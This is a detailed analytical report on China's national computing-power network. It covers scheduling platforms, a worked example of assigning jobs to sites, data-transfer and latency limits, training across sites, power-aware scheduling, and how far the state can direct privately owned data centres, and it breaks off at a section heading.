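Chinese sources use the word 调度, translated as either "scheduling" or "dispatch", for at least three services. A catalogue lists what is for sale and leaves the choice to the user. A broker takes the user's requirements and recommends a site or places the job there. A central scheduler controls the queue, deciding which job runs next and on which machines.

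The China Computing Power Platform is a catalogue. 林 reports that in September 2026 its "computing supermarket" had more than 2,000 products from over 200 providers and more than 10,000 registered business users. Developers can also use over 300 AI models through it.

The interconnection nodes combine a catalogue with a broker, and some regional platforms do more than the national plan requires. On Hubei's platform, according to CAICT, a user can submit a training or simulation job, choose to favour cost, speed, security, network delay or green electricity, and let the software find machines. Some of these functions may still be planned, because CAICT describes the benefits as coming once the platform is complete.

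Shenzhen's platform recommends resources and then sets up the virtual machines or software environments the customer needs. It draws on more than 130 pools with over 17,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing. One start-up used it to train a model on machines in Guizhou, more than a thousand kilometres away by the planned fibre route. Sichuan's platform is more like an online shop, where customers choose from more than twenty configurations and the platform opens the service for them. CAICT reports that it has just over ten customers.

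The National Supercomputing Internet is harder to classify. It had 7,200 products from 600 providers in January 2026, according to 人民網日本語版's *中国国家スパコンインターネット、ユーザーが100万人を突破* (2026), and connected more than 30 computing centres with over 150,000 accelerator cards. It also places jobs. *Най-големият изчислителен клъстер в Китай влезе в експлоатация* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes an AI agent that takes a request in ordinary language, plans the resources and runs the job.

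There is also good evidence that people use the system across sites. Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national research centre for high-performance computers, told 环球网 that an average user uses about three centres at once. The platform supplied around 10 billion core-hours in 2024 (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour), equivalent to about 1.1 million cores running all year.

The claim that it works as a central scheduler is weaker. In *织就算力一张网* (2026), a vice-president of a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon says that the Zhengzhou core node gives access to different regions and chip types through one scheduling system. He adds that moving work between centres and into quiet periods raised utilisation across the network from under 50% to full load, but he doesn't define utilisation or give a period. The core node also has more than 100,000 cards of its own, according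 to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online*, and scheduling those is ordinary data-centre management. Controlling queues at the other thirty or so centres would be much more significant, but his account does not establish that the node does this.

In August 2026, more than 20 dispatch operators joined the NDA's monitoring and dispatch platform, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). This suggests that many brokers, each with its own customers, share the platform, rather than all jobs entering one national queue. Pengcheng Laboratory runs a separate network, the China Computing Net, which links nodes in more than 20 cities, according to People's Daily Online's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. That report does not explain how the network assigns jobs.

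| Platform | Catalogue | Broker | Central scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Computing Power Platform | Yes | Not shown | Planned dispatch, type unclear |
| Interconnection nodes | Yes | Yes, to different degrees by region | Not shown |
| National Supercomputing Internet | Yes | Yes | Probably for the core node's own machines |
| Monitoring and dispatch platform | Not shown | Yes, through dispatch operators | Not shown |
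| China Computing Net | Not shown | Unclear | Unclear |

Telecom operators probably come closest to central scheduling across many sites. China Mobile and China Telecom each have software that manages their own data centres and brings in capacity from other owners. They can control queues on the machines they own, and they use other owners' machines under contract.

### The assignment problem

A broker or central scheduler has to decide which job goes where. In its simplest form this is a problem of minimising cost under constraints. Let *i* stand for a job and *s* for a site, and let xᵢₛ equal 1 if job *i* goes to site *s* and 0 otherwise. If cᵢₛ is the cost of running that job there, the scheduler should

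minimise Σᵢ Σₛ cᵢₛ xᵢₛ

subject to these conditions:

- **One site per job:** Σₛ xᵢₛ = 1 for every job.
- **Capacity:** Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢₛ ≤ Gₛ at every site, where gᵢ is the number of chips a job needs and Gₛ the number free. The sum covers jobs that run at the same time.
- **Chip type:** xᵢₛ = 0 if the site lacks chips that can run the job.
- **Deadline:** if xᵢₛ = 1, then waiting time + transfer time + running time ≤ Dᵢ, the time allowed for the job.
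- **Latency:** if xᵢₛ = 1, then the network delay between user and site must not exceed Lᵢ, the longest delay the user can accept.

As an example, three jobs need chips over thirty days. A hospital in Shanghai needs 40 chips around the clock for a model that analyses images during surgery, with a network delay of at most 10 milliseconds. An AI developer needs 8,000 linked chips for a thirty-day training run that must finish within 35 days. The Beijing studio needs its 400 chips for eight hours every night.

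Three sites have suitable chips free: 8,000 in Inner Mongolia, 1,000 in Beijing and 500 in Shanghai. Only the Shanghai site is close enough for the hospital. The chip counts are invented, but the electricity prices come from the China Mobile manager whom Global Times quoted. The example uses 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour for Inner Mongolia and, from the manager's range for the east, 0.76 for Beijing and 0.80 for Shanghai. Each chip draws 1.25 kilowatts, excluding cooling, as in the Amazon system described earlier.

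| Job | Electricity, kWh | Inner Mongolia, yuan | Beijing, yuan | Shanghai, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inference | 36,000 | 11,880 | 27,360 | 28,800 |
| Training run | 7,200,000 | 2,376,000 | 5,472,000 | 5,760,000 |
| Overnight rendering | 120,000 | 39,600 | 91,200 | 96,000 |

Inner Mongolia is cheapest for every job, but the training run fits nowhere else and uses all the capacity there. The hospital has to use Shanghai because of its latency limit. The studio can use Beijing or Shanghai, and Beijing is 4,800 yuan cheaper. The total bill is 2,496,000 yuan, less than 3% more than if all three jobs could have gone to Inner Mongolia.

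Almost all the savings come from the training run. Running it in Inner Mongolia instead of Beijing would save about 3.1 million yuan, assuming Beijing had room for it. Relaxing the hospital's latency limit would save very little because Inner Mongolia is already full. The hospital's job could move to Beijing, but the saving of 1,440 yuan a month would hardly justify running it farther from the surgeon.

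The order in which jobs arrive also matters. If the studio books first and takes the cheapest site, Inner Mongolia has only 7,600 chips left at night, and no site can take the training run. A scheduler avoids this mistake if it considers all the jobs together rather than serving each customer in turn.

Prices could also solve the problem. The studio gains 51,600 yuan a month by using Inner Mongolia instead of Beijing, and the developer would presumably pay far more than that to keep its training run possible. If the data centre can charge more for scarce capacity, the developer will outbid the studio. This is less likely at a subsidised public centre with fixed prices.

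Chinese executives disagree about who should combine computing capacity from different suppliers. In *算力网系统远比想象复杂* (2026), an interview with China Securities Journal, Tencent's cloud chief, Dowson Tong, says that matching different workloads to computing is a very complex optimisation problem. He points out that one workflow may need different kinds of computing and storage at different stages, and that distance from the data matters too. On the same newspaper page, Fang Lei, an executive at a computing provider, argues that users should combine the capacity themselves because they care most about the cost. Fang's argument is strongest for large AI companies with their own engineers. A hospital or small studio would probably rather pay a broker to do it.

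### What the simple model leaves out

Three jobs and three sites give only 27 possible assignments, two of which satisfy all the conditions, but twenty jobs and ten sites give 10^20 possible assignments. This kind of problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Practical schedulers therefore look for a good assignment rather than a perfect one. *四川省智算中心计算资源调度实施规范* (2025), a voluntary standard from Sichuan's communications society, suggests genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best assignments found so far.

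Electricity is also only part of the cost. A card-hour's electricity costs 0.54 to 0.59 yuan less in Inner Mongolia than at the eastern sites. If a provider there charged 10 yuan per card-hour, an eastern competitor could cancel the advantage with a 6% discount. Including cooling would not change the assignment if the overhead were the same at all three sites. Very large Chinese data centres used an average of 1.34 times as much electricity as their computers alone in 2025, and applying that ratio would raise every bill by about a third.

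Planners may also have goals besides saving money. The China Tower white paper describes scheduling as a trade-off between performance, cost, energy use and other goals. To weigh money against time, a scheduler needs an exchange rate between them, such as how many yuan to spend to avoid an hour's delay. The right rate differs greatly between a hospital and a film studio, and setting it involves a judgement about whose work matters most, which better software can't settle.

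The chip-type condition is particularly restrictive in China, where data centres use chips from many makers. CAICT notes that moving a model from one maker's chips to another's often requires extensive changes to its code. The white paper also proposes a combined score for processor speed, AI speed and memory, but a machine with plenty of memory and no usable accelerator might score well and still be unable to run the job.

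Some jobs need several kinds of machine in turn. 环球网 describes antibody design that alternates between physical simulation, which suits supercomputers, and a large AI model, which suits accelerators. Combining them with automated computing on the National Supercomputing Internet cut a month's calculation to a week. The scheduler has to place each stage separately and make sure the second site is free when the first has finished. *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, an official list of computing technologies for companies and institutes to develop, still included software for coordinating different chips across sites as a research assignment.

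### When every site has its own queue

In the example, one scheduler tracks every job and every free chip. But real data centres have local customers and their own queues, so the Sichuan standard divides the work between two levels. A global scheduler chooses the site and sets general policy, and a scheduler at the site assigns the chips, runs the job and reports back.

This arrangement reduces how much information the sites and the global scheduler must exchange. For example, a site has to report that 400 suitable GPUs will be free from 10 p.m., but not which servers they are in. Its operators can also replace a faulty chip without asking anyone, and keep its machines working if the connection to the global scheduler fails. The China Tower white paper adds a regional level in between, partly to keep the central system from becoming a bottleneck.

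But a summary can quickly become outdated. Suppose two brokers see the same 400 free chips just before 10 p.m. and each sends an eight-hour job. One job starts and the other joins the queue. If both customers need their results by 8 a.m., the queued job will miss the deadline.

The site can prevent double booking by reserving the chips until the studio's files arrive, but if the transfer takes two hours, 800 card-hours go unused. The NDA's platform has more than 20 dispatch operators, so scheduling involves a choice between some double booking and some idle capacity.

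The Sichuan standard also allows pre-emption, in which an urgent job takes chips from a running one. Rendering can tolerate this because the studio loses only the unfinished frames. But the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so taking away 400 of the 8,000 may stop all of them. If the developer had to pause for eight hours every night, its 30-day run would take 45 days and miss the deadline.

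Priorities are also harder to set when the machines have different owners. The standard sorts jobs into key, core and ordinary ones and reserves capacity for the most important. It also recommends weighted fair queuing, which gives each user a share of the machines according to a set weight, so that no single customer can occupy them indefinitely. A manager can decide which jobs are key within one company, but the operator of a data centre in Inner Mongolia may have no reason to prioritise the studio's urgent job unless a contract or a government order requires it.

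A distant scheduler may also misjudge how fast a site is. Wang Yue of CAICT attributes large differences in useful output between similar machines to how operators divide up jobs, manage network traffic, recover from faults and balance loads, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*. Suppose the thirty-day estimate for the training run assumed 40% of the chips' rated speed, but the Inner Mongolia site achieved only 30%. The run would take 40 days and miss its deadline by five, though its electricity would still cost less than in Beijing.

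### How much capacity a platform can actually schedule

Schedulable capacity is the part of monitored capacity that a platform can send jobs to. According to Global Times, the NDA's platform could schedule 110,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to roughly 110,000 H100 chips, and was about 7% of the national total of 1.59 million PFLOPS.

The Global Times summary does not define "schedulable", but China Mobile's work in Sichuan, which CAICT describes, shows what the term may involve. The company first gave its machines identifiers and installed a gateway, which was enough to make more than 540 PFLOPS visible to the provincial platform. It then marked which part of that capacity was open to scheduling and connected the functions for starting and ending a customer's service. If the NDA uses the term this way, its 110,000 PFLOPS comes from machines whose owners have agreed to accept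 outside jobs and have built the necessary connection.

Machines open to outside jobs may still be busy. If they were as busy as the national average, which MIIT reported as 71.4% for June 2026, only about 31,000 PFLOPS would have been available at a typical moment, or 2% of the national total. This estimate is rough because MIIT does not define its rate and machines open to outside jobs may be less busy than others.

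MIIT's interconnection platform is separate. It had 117 EFLOPS (117,000 PFLOPS) in December 2025, which is also easy to confuse with this figure because the amounts and dates are almost the same. MIIT's number covers all the capacity that providers have connected, whether or not the platform can place a job on it.

The NDA's August 2026 update gave no new figure for schedulable capacity. The platform was still in trial operation earlier that month, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*. If schedulable capacity had stayed at 110,000 PFLOPS, its share of the national total would have fallen from 7% to 4.5% by the end of July. Keeping the share at 7% would have required about 170,000 PFLOPS.

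Local plans suggest that schedulable capacity will rise, though their figures may not measure the same thing. Shenzhen expected its city platform to have more than 40,000 PFLOPS of schedulable capacity by the end of 2025, over a third of the NDA's national figure for that date. In *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), Chongqing set a target of 100,000 PFLOPS by 2027, nearly as much as the NDA could schedule nationwide at the end of 2025. The same plan includes computing bases in Xinjiang, so Chongqing may be counting machines that another region also counts.

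## What limits moving work between regions

A data centre that accepts outside jobs will still be unsuitable for some of them. Chinese officials want computing to be as convenient as electricity, and Fang Lei's company, a computing provider, already charges 18 yuan for a unit named after the kilowatt-hour. Fang told China Securities Journal that one unit equals 312 trillion operations per second for one hour.

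But using a distant data centre takes more work than using electricity from a distant power station. The user has to send the job and its data, wait for the results, and make sure the software runs on the chips there. Xia Lixue, who runs the computing company Infinigence, told the same newspaper that the network moves tasks, data and results rather than computing power itself.

### Sending the data

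Engineers measure a link's capacity in gigabits per second (Gbps), or billions of bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so the shortest possible transfer time is

seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

A petabyte is 10^15 bytes, enough to fill a thousand one-terabyte laptops.

| Link speed | Time to send one petabyte at full rate |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | 9.3 days |
| 100 Gbps | 22 hours |
| 400 Gbps | 5.6 hours |

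Some Chinese claims are far more optimistic. In a January 2026 account in 环球网, a member of a data-centre team in Guizhou said a company in the Greater Bay Area could send a petabyte to Guizhou in a few minutes. Even doing it in ten minutes would take more than 13,000 Gbps, or 34 links of 400 Gbps. A whole cable might carry that much, but one customer is unlikely to rent it. According to the same account, a new direct cable cut delay by 33%, but that hardly shortens a transfer this large.

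A demonstration in December 2025 gives a better idea of what a good link can do. According to Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025), researchers sent 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to a university in Wuhan in about 1.6 hours, which implies 100 Gbps. The newspaper compares this with 699 days over the ordinary internet, which implies less than 10 Mbps. Many home connections are faster than that, so much of the improvement comes from comparing the link with a very slow line.

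In another test at the same event, the researchers set up two 50 Gbps channels, one with reserved capacity and one without, and then added 50 Gbps of competing traffic. The reserved channel kept its speed, while the other fell from 42 Gbps to less than 1 Gbps, a rate at which moving a petabyte would take more than three months.

Speed can collapse like this because a crowded network drops packets, the small pieces into which computers divide data. The protocols that link AI servers often respond by resending a lot of data and slowing down. Distance makes this worse. On a 100 Gbps link with a 20-millisecond round trip, the sender transmits another 250 megabytes before it can detect a missing packet. Liu Yunjie, in the article that Ginger River translated, cites experiments on traditional networks in which losing more than 0.5% of packets halved transmission efficiency and losing more than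 1% cut it almost to zero.

Reserved links avoid the problem but are expensive, though their price is falling. Fang says a 100 Gbps link between Jinan and Beijing, roughly 400 kilometres apart, now rents for 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, down from perhaps more than a million two years earlier. At that rate, the rent would use up a third to a half of the 51,600 yuan a month that the Beijing film studio in the earlier example could save on electricity in Inner Mongolia. A longer link would presumably cost more. The rent would be trivial compared with the roughly 3.1 million yuan that the 8,000-chip training run would save.

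Large training runs also need little data relative to the amount of computing they do. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, is 60 terabytes. Sending it at 100 Gbps takes 80 minutes, and training on it then takes weeks.

Faster links don't help when companies can't or won't send their data elsewhere. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing and a partner institute, reports that many companies hesitate to rent cloud computing because they can't let their data leave or don't trust the machines.

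### Waiting for the answer

Latency is the delay before data arrive, however small the message. Light travels through ordinary glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each 1,000 kilometres adds at least 5 milliseconds each way, regardless of bandwidth.

CAICT reported in August 2025 network delays of at most 20 milliseconds between national hubs, 5 milliseconds from a cluster to major cities nearby and 1 millisecond between sites in the same region, according to China Securities Journal. By March 2026, every province could also reach the hubs within 20 milliseconds. The best-connected hub, Chengdu–Chongqing, reached the others in 12.4 milliseconds, according to China Central Television. These reports don't specify whether the delay is one-way or a round trip. If it is one-way, a user waits up to 40 milliseconds for the round trip, excluding computing time.

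A person asking a chatbot a question would not notice either delay, because the model usually takes much longer to answer. Document processing, film rendering and overnight analysis can tolerate delays of minutes. The hospital in the earlier example needs a nearby site because its limit during surgery is 10 milliseconds. A factory that uses a remote model to control fast machinery also needs a site nearby.

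Many programs fall between these cases because they send a long series of small requests. If a program queries a database 1,000 times, waiting for each answer before sending the next query, a 20-millisecond round trip adds 20 seconds, compared with one second for a 1-millisecond round trip. Moving the program and its database together avoids this delay, but moving only the program can make it too slow to use.

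### Programs written for one maker's chips

Even when the data have arrived and a site has enough free chips, a program written for Nvidia's chips may not run on Huawei's. Developers usually write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, which describes a model as a series of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation, the framework calls a kernel, a small program that carries out the operation on a particular kind of chip. The kernel determines how the tables are divided to fit the chip's fast memory, how many calculations run at once and which number format is used. Kernels for Nvidia chips depend on Nvidia's CUDA software, so other chipmakers have to supply their own kernels.

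If the other maker has a good kernel for every operation, the developer may have to change only a few lines of code. If a kernel is missing, somebody has to write it, or the framework may run that step on an ordinary processor, which slows the whole job. Different kernels can also round numbers differently, so a careful developer rechecks the model's results.

Training is harder to move than inference because it needs extra kernels to calculate corrections to the model and a communication library that lets the chips exchange results. *H2*, a paper on training with more than 1,000 chips from several makers, identifies differences in these kernels and libraries as obstacles. Xia counts more than ten kinds of chip in Chinese computing centres, with no common compilers or communication protocols.

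Translation layers remove some of this work. Some convert CUDA instructions into another chipmaker's equivalents. Others take a finished model in a common format, such as ONNX, and prepare it for whichever chip is available. They can often get a program running without a rewrite, but they can't guarantee its speed, because the best way to divide a calculation depends on the chip. They are most useful for inference with popular models, which use a fairly small set of well-known operations.

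周 and colleagues take a simpler approach. Their system stores ready-made software packages for different chips, and the scheduler picks the one that fits. This works well for models that someone has already adapted, but a customer with an unusual model still has to adapt it.

They also tested training on two makers' chips at once, adding four cards from the Chinese company Iluvatar to 24 Nvidia H20s. With 17% more cards, the system processed 11% more examples per second than the H20s had alone at one site. 周 and colleagues put the efficiency at 95% per card, but each Iluvatar card holds two chips, so the efficiency per chip is about 84%. Neither percentage means much when the chips differ in speed, but the test shows that training on mixed chips can work across owners and regions.

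The National Supercomputing Internet has a more cautious plan. Cao Zhennan told China Securities Journal that the network would connect machines of the same design first and different designs later. He expects the commercial differences between owners to be harder to resolve than the technical ones.

### Training one model at several sites

Developers often train a large model by giving each group of chips a complete copy and a different batch of examples. Each group calculates how to change the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce its errors. The groups then average their changes before starting the next round. This keeps the copies identical, but it also means that one slow link delays every chip.

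*Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that exchanging all the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model involves sending about 400 gigabytes, which takes 32 seconds at 100 Gbps. Liu told Science and Technology Daily that one training round for a model of at least this size took about 16 seconds on his test network. Exchanging all the parameters after each round would triple that time, unless the chips could calculate and communicate simultaneously.

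One solution is to split the model's layers between sites, so that the sites never exchange parameters. The first site runs the examples through its layers and sends the intermediate results to the second, which finishes the calculation and sends corrections back.

Purple Mountain Laboratories used this method in a test that is almost certainly the source of Liu's 98% figure, because Liu is the laboratories' chief scientist and both the distance and the percentage match. In the test, 周 and colleagues trained an enlarged version of the open model Mixtral, with 101 billion parameters, on 24 H20 chips, and compared training at one site with training across two sites joined by 2,000 kilometres of fibre.

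In the smaller of their two set-ups, each round used 30 text sequences of 16,384 tokens, or 491,520 tokens in total. Mixtral's layers pass on 4,096 numbers per token, at two bytes each, so the traffic in both directions was about

2 × 491,520 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 8 gigabytes

This is one-fiftieth of a full 400-gigabyte exchange.

| Set-up | One site, seconds per round | Two sites, seconds per round | Two-site efficiency |
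|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sequences | 60.7 | 68.4 | 88.75% |
| 30 sequences, with calculation and communication overlapping at two sites | 60.7 | 64.4 | 94.26% |
| 128 sequences | 210.4 | 214.8 | 97.95% |

The 98% therefore depends on large rounds, which spread the delay over more work. The settings for the last comparison list overlapping as off, but the small delay suggests it was on. Developers can't enlarge rounds indefinitely, because extra examples eventually improve each update very little.

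The result also depends on the network. When the researchers added competing traffic, a round that had taken 68 seconds took 171 seconds without reserved capacity and 70 seconds with it. Limiting a link to 0.4 Gbps increased the time to 185 seconds.

The weak point of the test is its scale. Liu says a model of this size needs more than 500,000 rounds. At 215 seconds per round, that would take 24 chips over three years, so the test measured speed rather than a complete training run. The H20 is also slow for an AI chip, which gives the network more time to transfer data. Running 8,000 H20s in the same groups of 24 would require an average of about 180 Gbps in each direction. H100s are nearly seven times as fast, so they would need about 1,200 Gbps. However, the white paper is mainly about companies adapting existing models with a few dozen chips, and the test is realistic for them.

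Another solution is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for a fixed number of rounds before the sites combine their progress. If θ is the shared model, θᵢ is site *i*'s copy after those rounds, *N* is the number of sites and γ controls the size of the update, then

new θ = θ − γ × (1/N) × Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ)

If 64 rounds of 16 seconds each pass between exchanges, a 32-second exchange adds only 3% to the training time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and combining them may produce a worse model than constant synchronisation would.

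Sites with different chips also finish at different times. If each site sends its update when ready, none has to wait, but some updates are then based on an old version of the model. Li and colleagues found that a simple version of this approach failed to train a one-billion-parameter model properly on four simulated clusters. Their system, Di-PS, uses a central server to compare each update with earlier ones and reduce the influence of any that are abnormal.

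A later run used Di-PS to train a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 10,000 accelerators in nine clusters, adding less than 6% to the training time. The system tolerated 31 failures in 33 days at a new cluster. This is much stronger evidence that training across clusters works at scale than the Purple Mountain test provided.

Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei ran another large test, using 1,024 GPUs at two sites 120 kilometres apart, and limited the loss of performance to 3% (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*). Both companies sell network services or equipment, so they have an interest in good results. The distance is also short, with a one-way delay of about 0.6 milliseconds.

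Splitting a job across sites also requires every site to have chips free at the same time. In one of the Purple Mountain tests, another user took some of the chips after the scheduler had offered them but before the customer accepted. The job could start only after the scheduler displaced less urgent work.

Most customers don't need to split a job across sites. Li and colleagues cite research that more than 98% of jobs involving large language models need fewer than 100 accelerators. These jobs fit at one site, so a national network mainly has to find that site. Splitting is worthwhile for the few developers whose training runs are too large for any single site available to them.

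### Following the electricity supply

Schedulers can also move work to suit the power grid, either by sending it where electricity is plentiful or by delaying it until supply rises. *算电协同技术白皮书* (唐, 贾 and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work at a data centre beside wind and solar farms in north-western China. From 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., when solar output is high, the data centre runs as many delay-tolerant jobs as it can. From 5 to 7 p.m., as the sun sets, it keeps only urgent jobs running. Overnight, it adjusts its workload to match the changing output of the wind farms.

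They also report a 2023 trial in which Alibaba and North China Electric Power University moved AI training from Hangzhou to Inner Mongolia, cutting electricity costs by 15% and carbon emissions by 20%. Electricity in Inner Mongolia now costs less than half as much as in the east, so a 15% saving seems small. One possible reason is that only part of the work moved.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Hierarchical Co-Optimization Framework for Coordinated Task Scheduling and Power Dispatch*, simulated joint control of a power grid and a computing network. Their software plans a day ahead which power stations to run, then places jobs in real time according to electricity prices and carbon emissions. It completed 98.5% of tasks and, compared with other methods, reduced emissions by 16.2%, operating costs by 12.7% and wasted renewable energy by more than 60%. In practice, the grid and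 the data centres have different operators, and 唐 and colleagues note that grid operators want stability while those who schedule computing jobs want to keep machines busy.

Chips are so expensive that providers have a strong reason not to delay work until power is cheaper. An H100 uses about 1 yuan of electricity an hour at the Shanghai price, while an hour of its computing would sell for about 58 yuan at Fang's price. A provider with customers waiting would lose far more by pausing the chip than it could save on electricity. Delaying work makes sense mainly when chips would have been idle at some point anyway, or when the grid operator pays for the flexibility.

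Moving work to another region is easier to justify because the chips there can start on it immediately. A developer can even move a training run in progress by saving its state. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the saved state might be 1.5 terabytes, which takes two minutes to send at 100 Gbps. The new site still needs enough compatible chips and a copy of the training data.

Some estimates of the potential are too high. 唐 and colleagues cite research that Chinese data centres could offer the grid about 30 gigawatts of flexibility. They also put data centres' electricity use in 2023 at just over 150 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 17 gigawatts. Data centres can't cut their demand by more than they use, so the 30-gigawatt figure must include future growth or something besides moving and delaying jobs.

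### Which jobs move most easily

The size of the receiving centre, as well as its distance, limits what work can move there. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) advises that training large general-purpose models requires clusters of around 10,000 high-end chips, while centres with a few hundred PFLOPS are enough for inference and for training or adapting smaller models.

| Job | How readily it moves | Main limit |
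|---|---|---|
| Film rendering and overnight analysis | Very readily | Size of the files |
| Adapting an existing model with a few dozen chips | Readily | Private data and compatible software |
| Chatbot answers | Readily within the 20-millisecond range | A working copy of the model at each site |
| Large training run at one distant site | Readily before it starts, with more effort afterwards | Enough linked, compatible chips |
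| Analysis of a petabyte of new data | Only with a fast reserved link | Transfer time |
| Large training run split between sites | With special software and good links | Synchronisation and chips free at the same time |
| Program that constantly queries a local database | Poorly unless the database moves too | Accumulated delay |
| Surgical imaging and control of fast machinery | Only to a nearby site | Latency |

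## How far the state can direct machines it does not own

The film studio in the earlier example needs 400 chips overnight, and a data centre in Inner Mongolia could run the job. The data centre's owner can decline the job if a computing broker offers it, whereas a power station must follow instructions from the grid's control room. Chinese officials use the same word, 调度 (dispatch), for what the broker and the control room do.

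### Four grades of authority

A state can have four grades of authority over other people's computers, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | What the state does | What happens to the 400 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Publishes what capacity exists and where | The studio may find the owner and make an offer |
| Brokerage | Introduces buyers and sellers, or places jobs under contract | The owner runs the job if it has agreed to |
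| Conditions | Makes a subsidy, permit or power supply depend on the owner's behaviour | The owner can refuse but may lose something it needs |
| Command | Orders the owner to run or stop a job | The owner complies or breaks the law |

The same agreement to join a dispatch platform can give the state different degrees of control, depending on what the owner would lose by refusing. The platform is a broker if the owner can decline without penalty, but if the owner must join to get a building permit, joining has become a condition of building.

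The grades on this scale matter most for private companies such as Tencent and Alibaba. The Chinese state controls the three big telecom operators, which run many of the country's data centres, so it can direct them as a shareholder without any rule about dispatch.

### What the national documents require

Most of the duties in the national documents fall on officials. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported that five agencies issued implementation opinions on the computing network in December 2023. The opinions are usually known by their number, 1779. According to South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*, the agencies had to ensure that the national hubs supplied most of the country's computing power by 2025 and that at least 80% of the centres' electricity was green.

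An NDA official explained the opinions in an interview, *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024). The official described a network that the government guides and the market operates, in which western hubs pair with eastern and central cities to arrange transfers of work. The plan was to connect "all kinds" of computing resources. That could include private clouds (machines reserved for one organisation) and companies' own clusters, but the official did not say that their owners had to join.

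MIIT's interconnection action plan of May 2025 covers only public computing power, not private clouds or internal clusters. MIIT sent it to provincial regulators and the big telecom operators, aiming to connect the public capacity of all leading computing companies by 2026. The plan mostly uses the verbs "encourage", "guide" and "support", and sets no penalty for staying out. MIIT also planned common rules for leaving, which would make little sense if participation were compulsory.

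Under Shanghai's notice on industry nodes, computing resources need identifiers to enter the network's market. A company that refuses identifiers loses access to that market but can still sell directly to customers, so its loss depends on how much business the nodes attract.

Cloud and data-centre companies may also face informal pressure. They need telecom licences from MIIT or its provincial offices, and few would be comfortable refusing a request from the body that licenses them. The action plan doesn't link licences to interconnection, but a company may still worry that refusing to connect could affect its licence.

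Wang and Wu report that the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for an integrated national network. The plan also includes a monitoring and dispatch platform, with standards for connecting and pooling resources. But none of its 20 headline indicators, eight of which are binding, measures computing power. The plan supports market-based operation and suggests that governments buy or rent computing services. Renting is probably the simplest way for a state to direct machines it doesn't own, because a customer can choose which jobs the machines run.

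Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) lists the network and a national blockchain network among several digital projects in the October 2026 guidelines of the Central Committee and State Council. The article mentions no new duties for the machines' owners.

The unified platform in the communications plan of November 2026 could lead to stronger central dispatch. Global Times reports that the government will support companies building clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, but mentions no requirement to open those clusters to the platform. The platform's operating rules will matter more than the word "schedule", because a broker with no power to compel owners can also schedule jobs.

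Reporting covers more machines than dispatch does. The announcements of MIIT's 2024 register and its January 2026 monitoring order do not exclude machines that a company keeps for its own use. Companies must comply with an order to report, but it only gives the state information about a machine, not control over the jobs it runs.

| Document | Grade | Who must connect | Who must report | Cost of refusal | Private clouds and own clusters |
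|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions No. 1779, December 2023 | Brokerage for jobs, conditions for sites | No company duty described | No company duty described | None described for jobs | Possibly covered |
| Interconnection plan, May 2025 | Information and brokerage | Leading companies' public capacity, as a goal | Providers that join | No access to the nodes' market | Excluded |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Information and brokerage | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | None specified | Not specified |
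| Central guidelines, October 2026 | Political endorsement | No duty reported | No duty reported | None reported | Not specified |
| Communications plan, November 2026 | Information; grade of dispatch unclear | No duty reported | No duty reported | None reported | Not specified |
| Register and monitoring order, 2024–26 | Information, with compulsory reporting | Regions and key companies | Larger centres, regions and key companies | Not specified | Not excluded |

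### Permits, power and subsidies

The state has much more leverage before a data centre opens, because a company can decline a broker's offer but needs land to build and power to run its chips. In the 2021 plan for national computing hubs, the NDRC and its partners already wanted to coordinate policies on land, energy, water and electricity for data centres.

The rules on location have become stricter. Under the July 2024 *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a plan for greener data centres, new large centres should preferably be in the national hubs' clusters. In November 2025, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said they must in principle be there, according to the newspaper 中国能源报 (2025). "In principle" leaves room for exceptions, but a company planning a large centre elsewhere would need a good reason.

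Under the 2024 plan, a city should also in principle plan no new large data centres if less than half the rack space is in use across its centres that have operated for at least a year. Sending outside jobs to the city's idle chips would not help it pass this test, which counts racks with equipment in them, however little work the equipment does. A city could therefore pass with full racks and idle chips, even though idle chips are the waste that dispatch should reduce.

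These conditions mostly affect buildings. Cutting off a running centre's electricity because it refused one outside job, such as a night of film rendering, would also stop every other customer's work. Officials could require centres to accept outside jobs as a condition of new permits, but the published conditions concern location, occupancy and energy.

Subsidies are easier to adjust. In its June 2026 plan, Chongqing promises more computing vouchers (public discounts for customers) and may combine them with loans. If customers can spend vouchers only with providers on a city's platform, providers have a good reason to join. Chongqing also wants computing companies to take part in its Xinjiang computing base on market terms. City departments are responsible for meeting Chongqing's 2027 target for schedulable capacity, which is more than three times the 2025 level, and they have to find willing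 owners.

### Shanghai's call for partners

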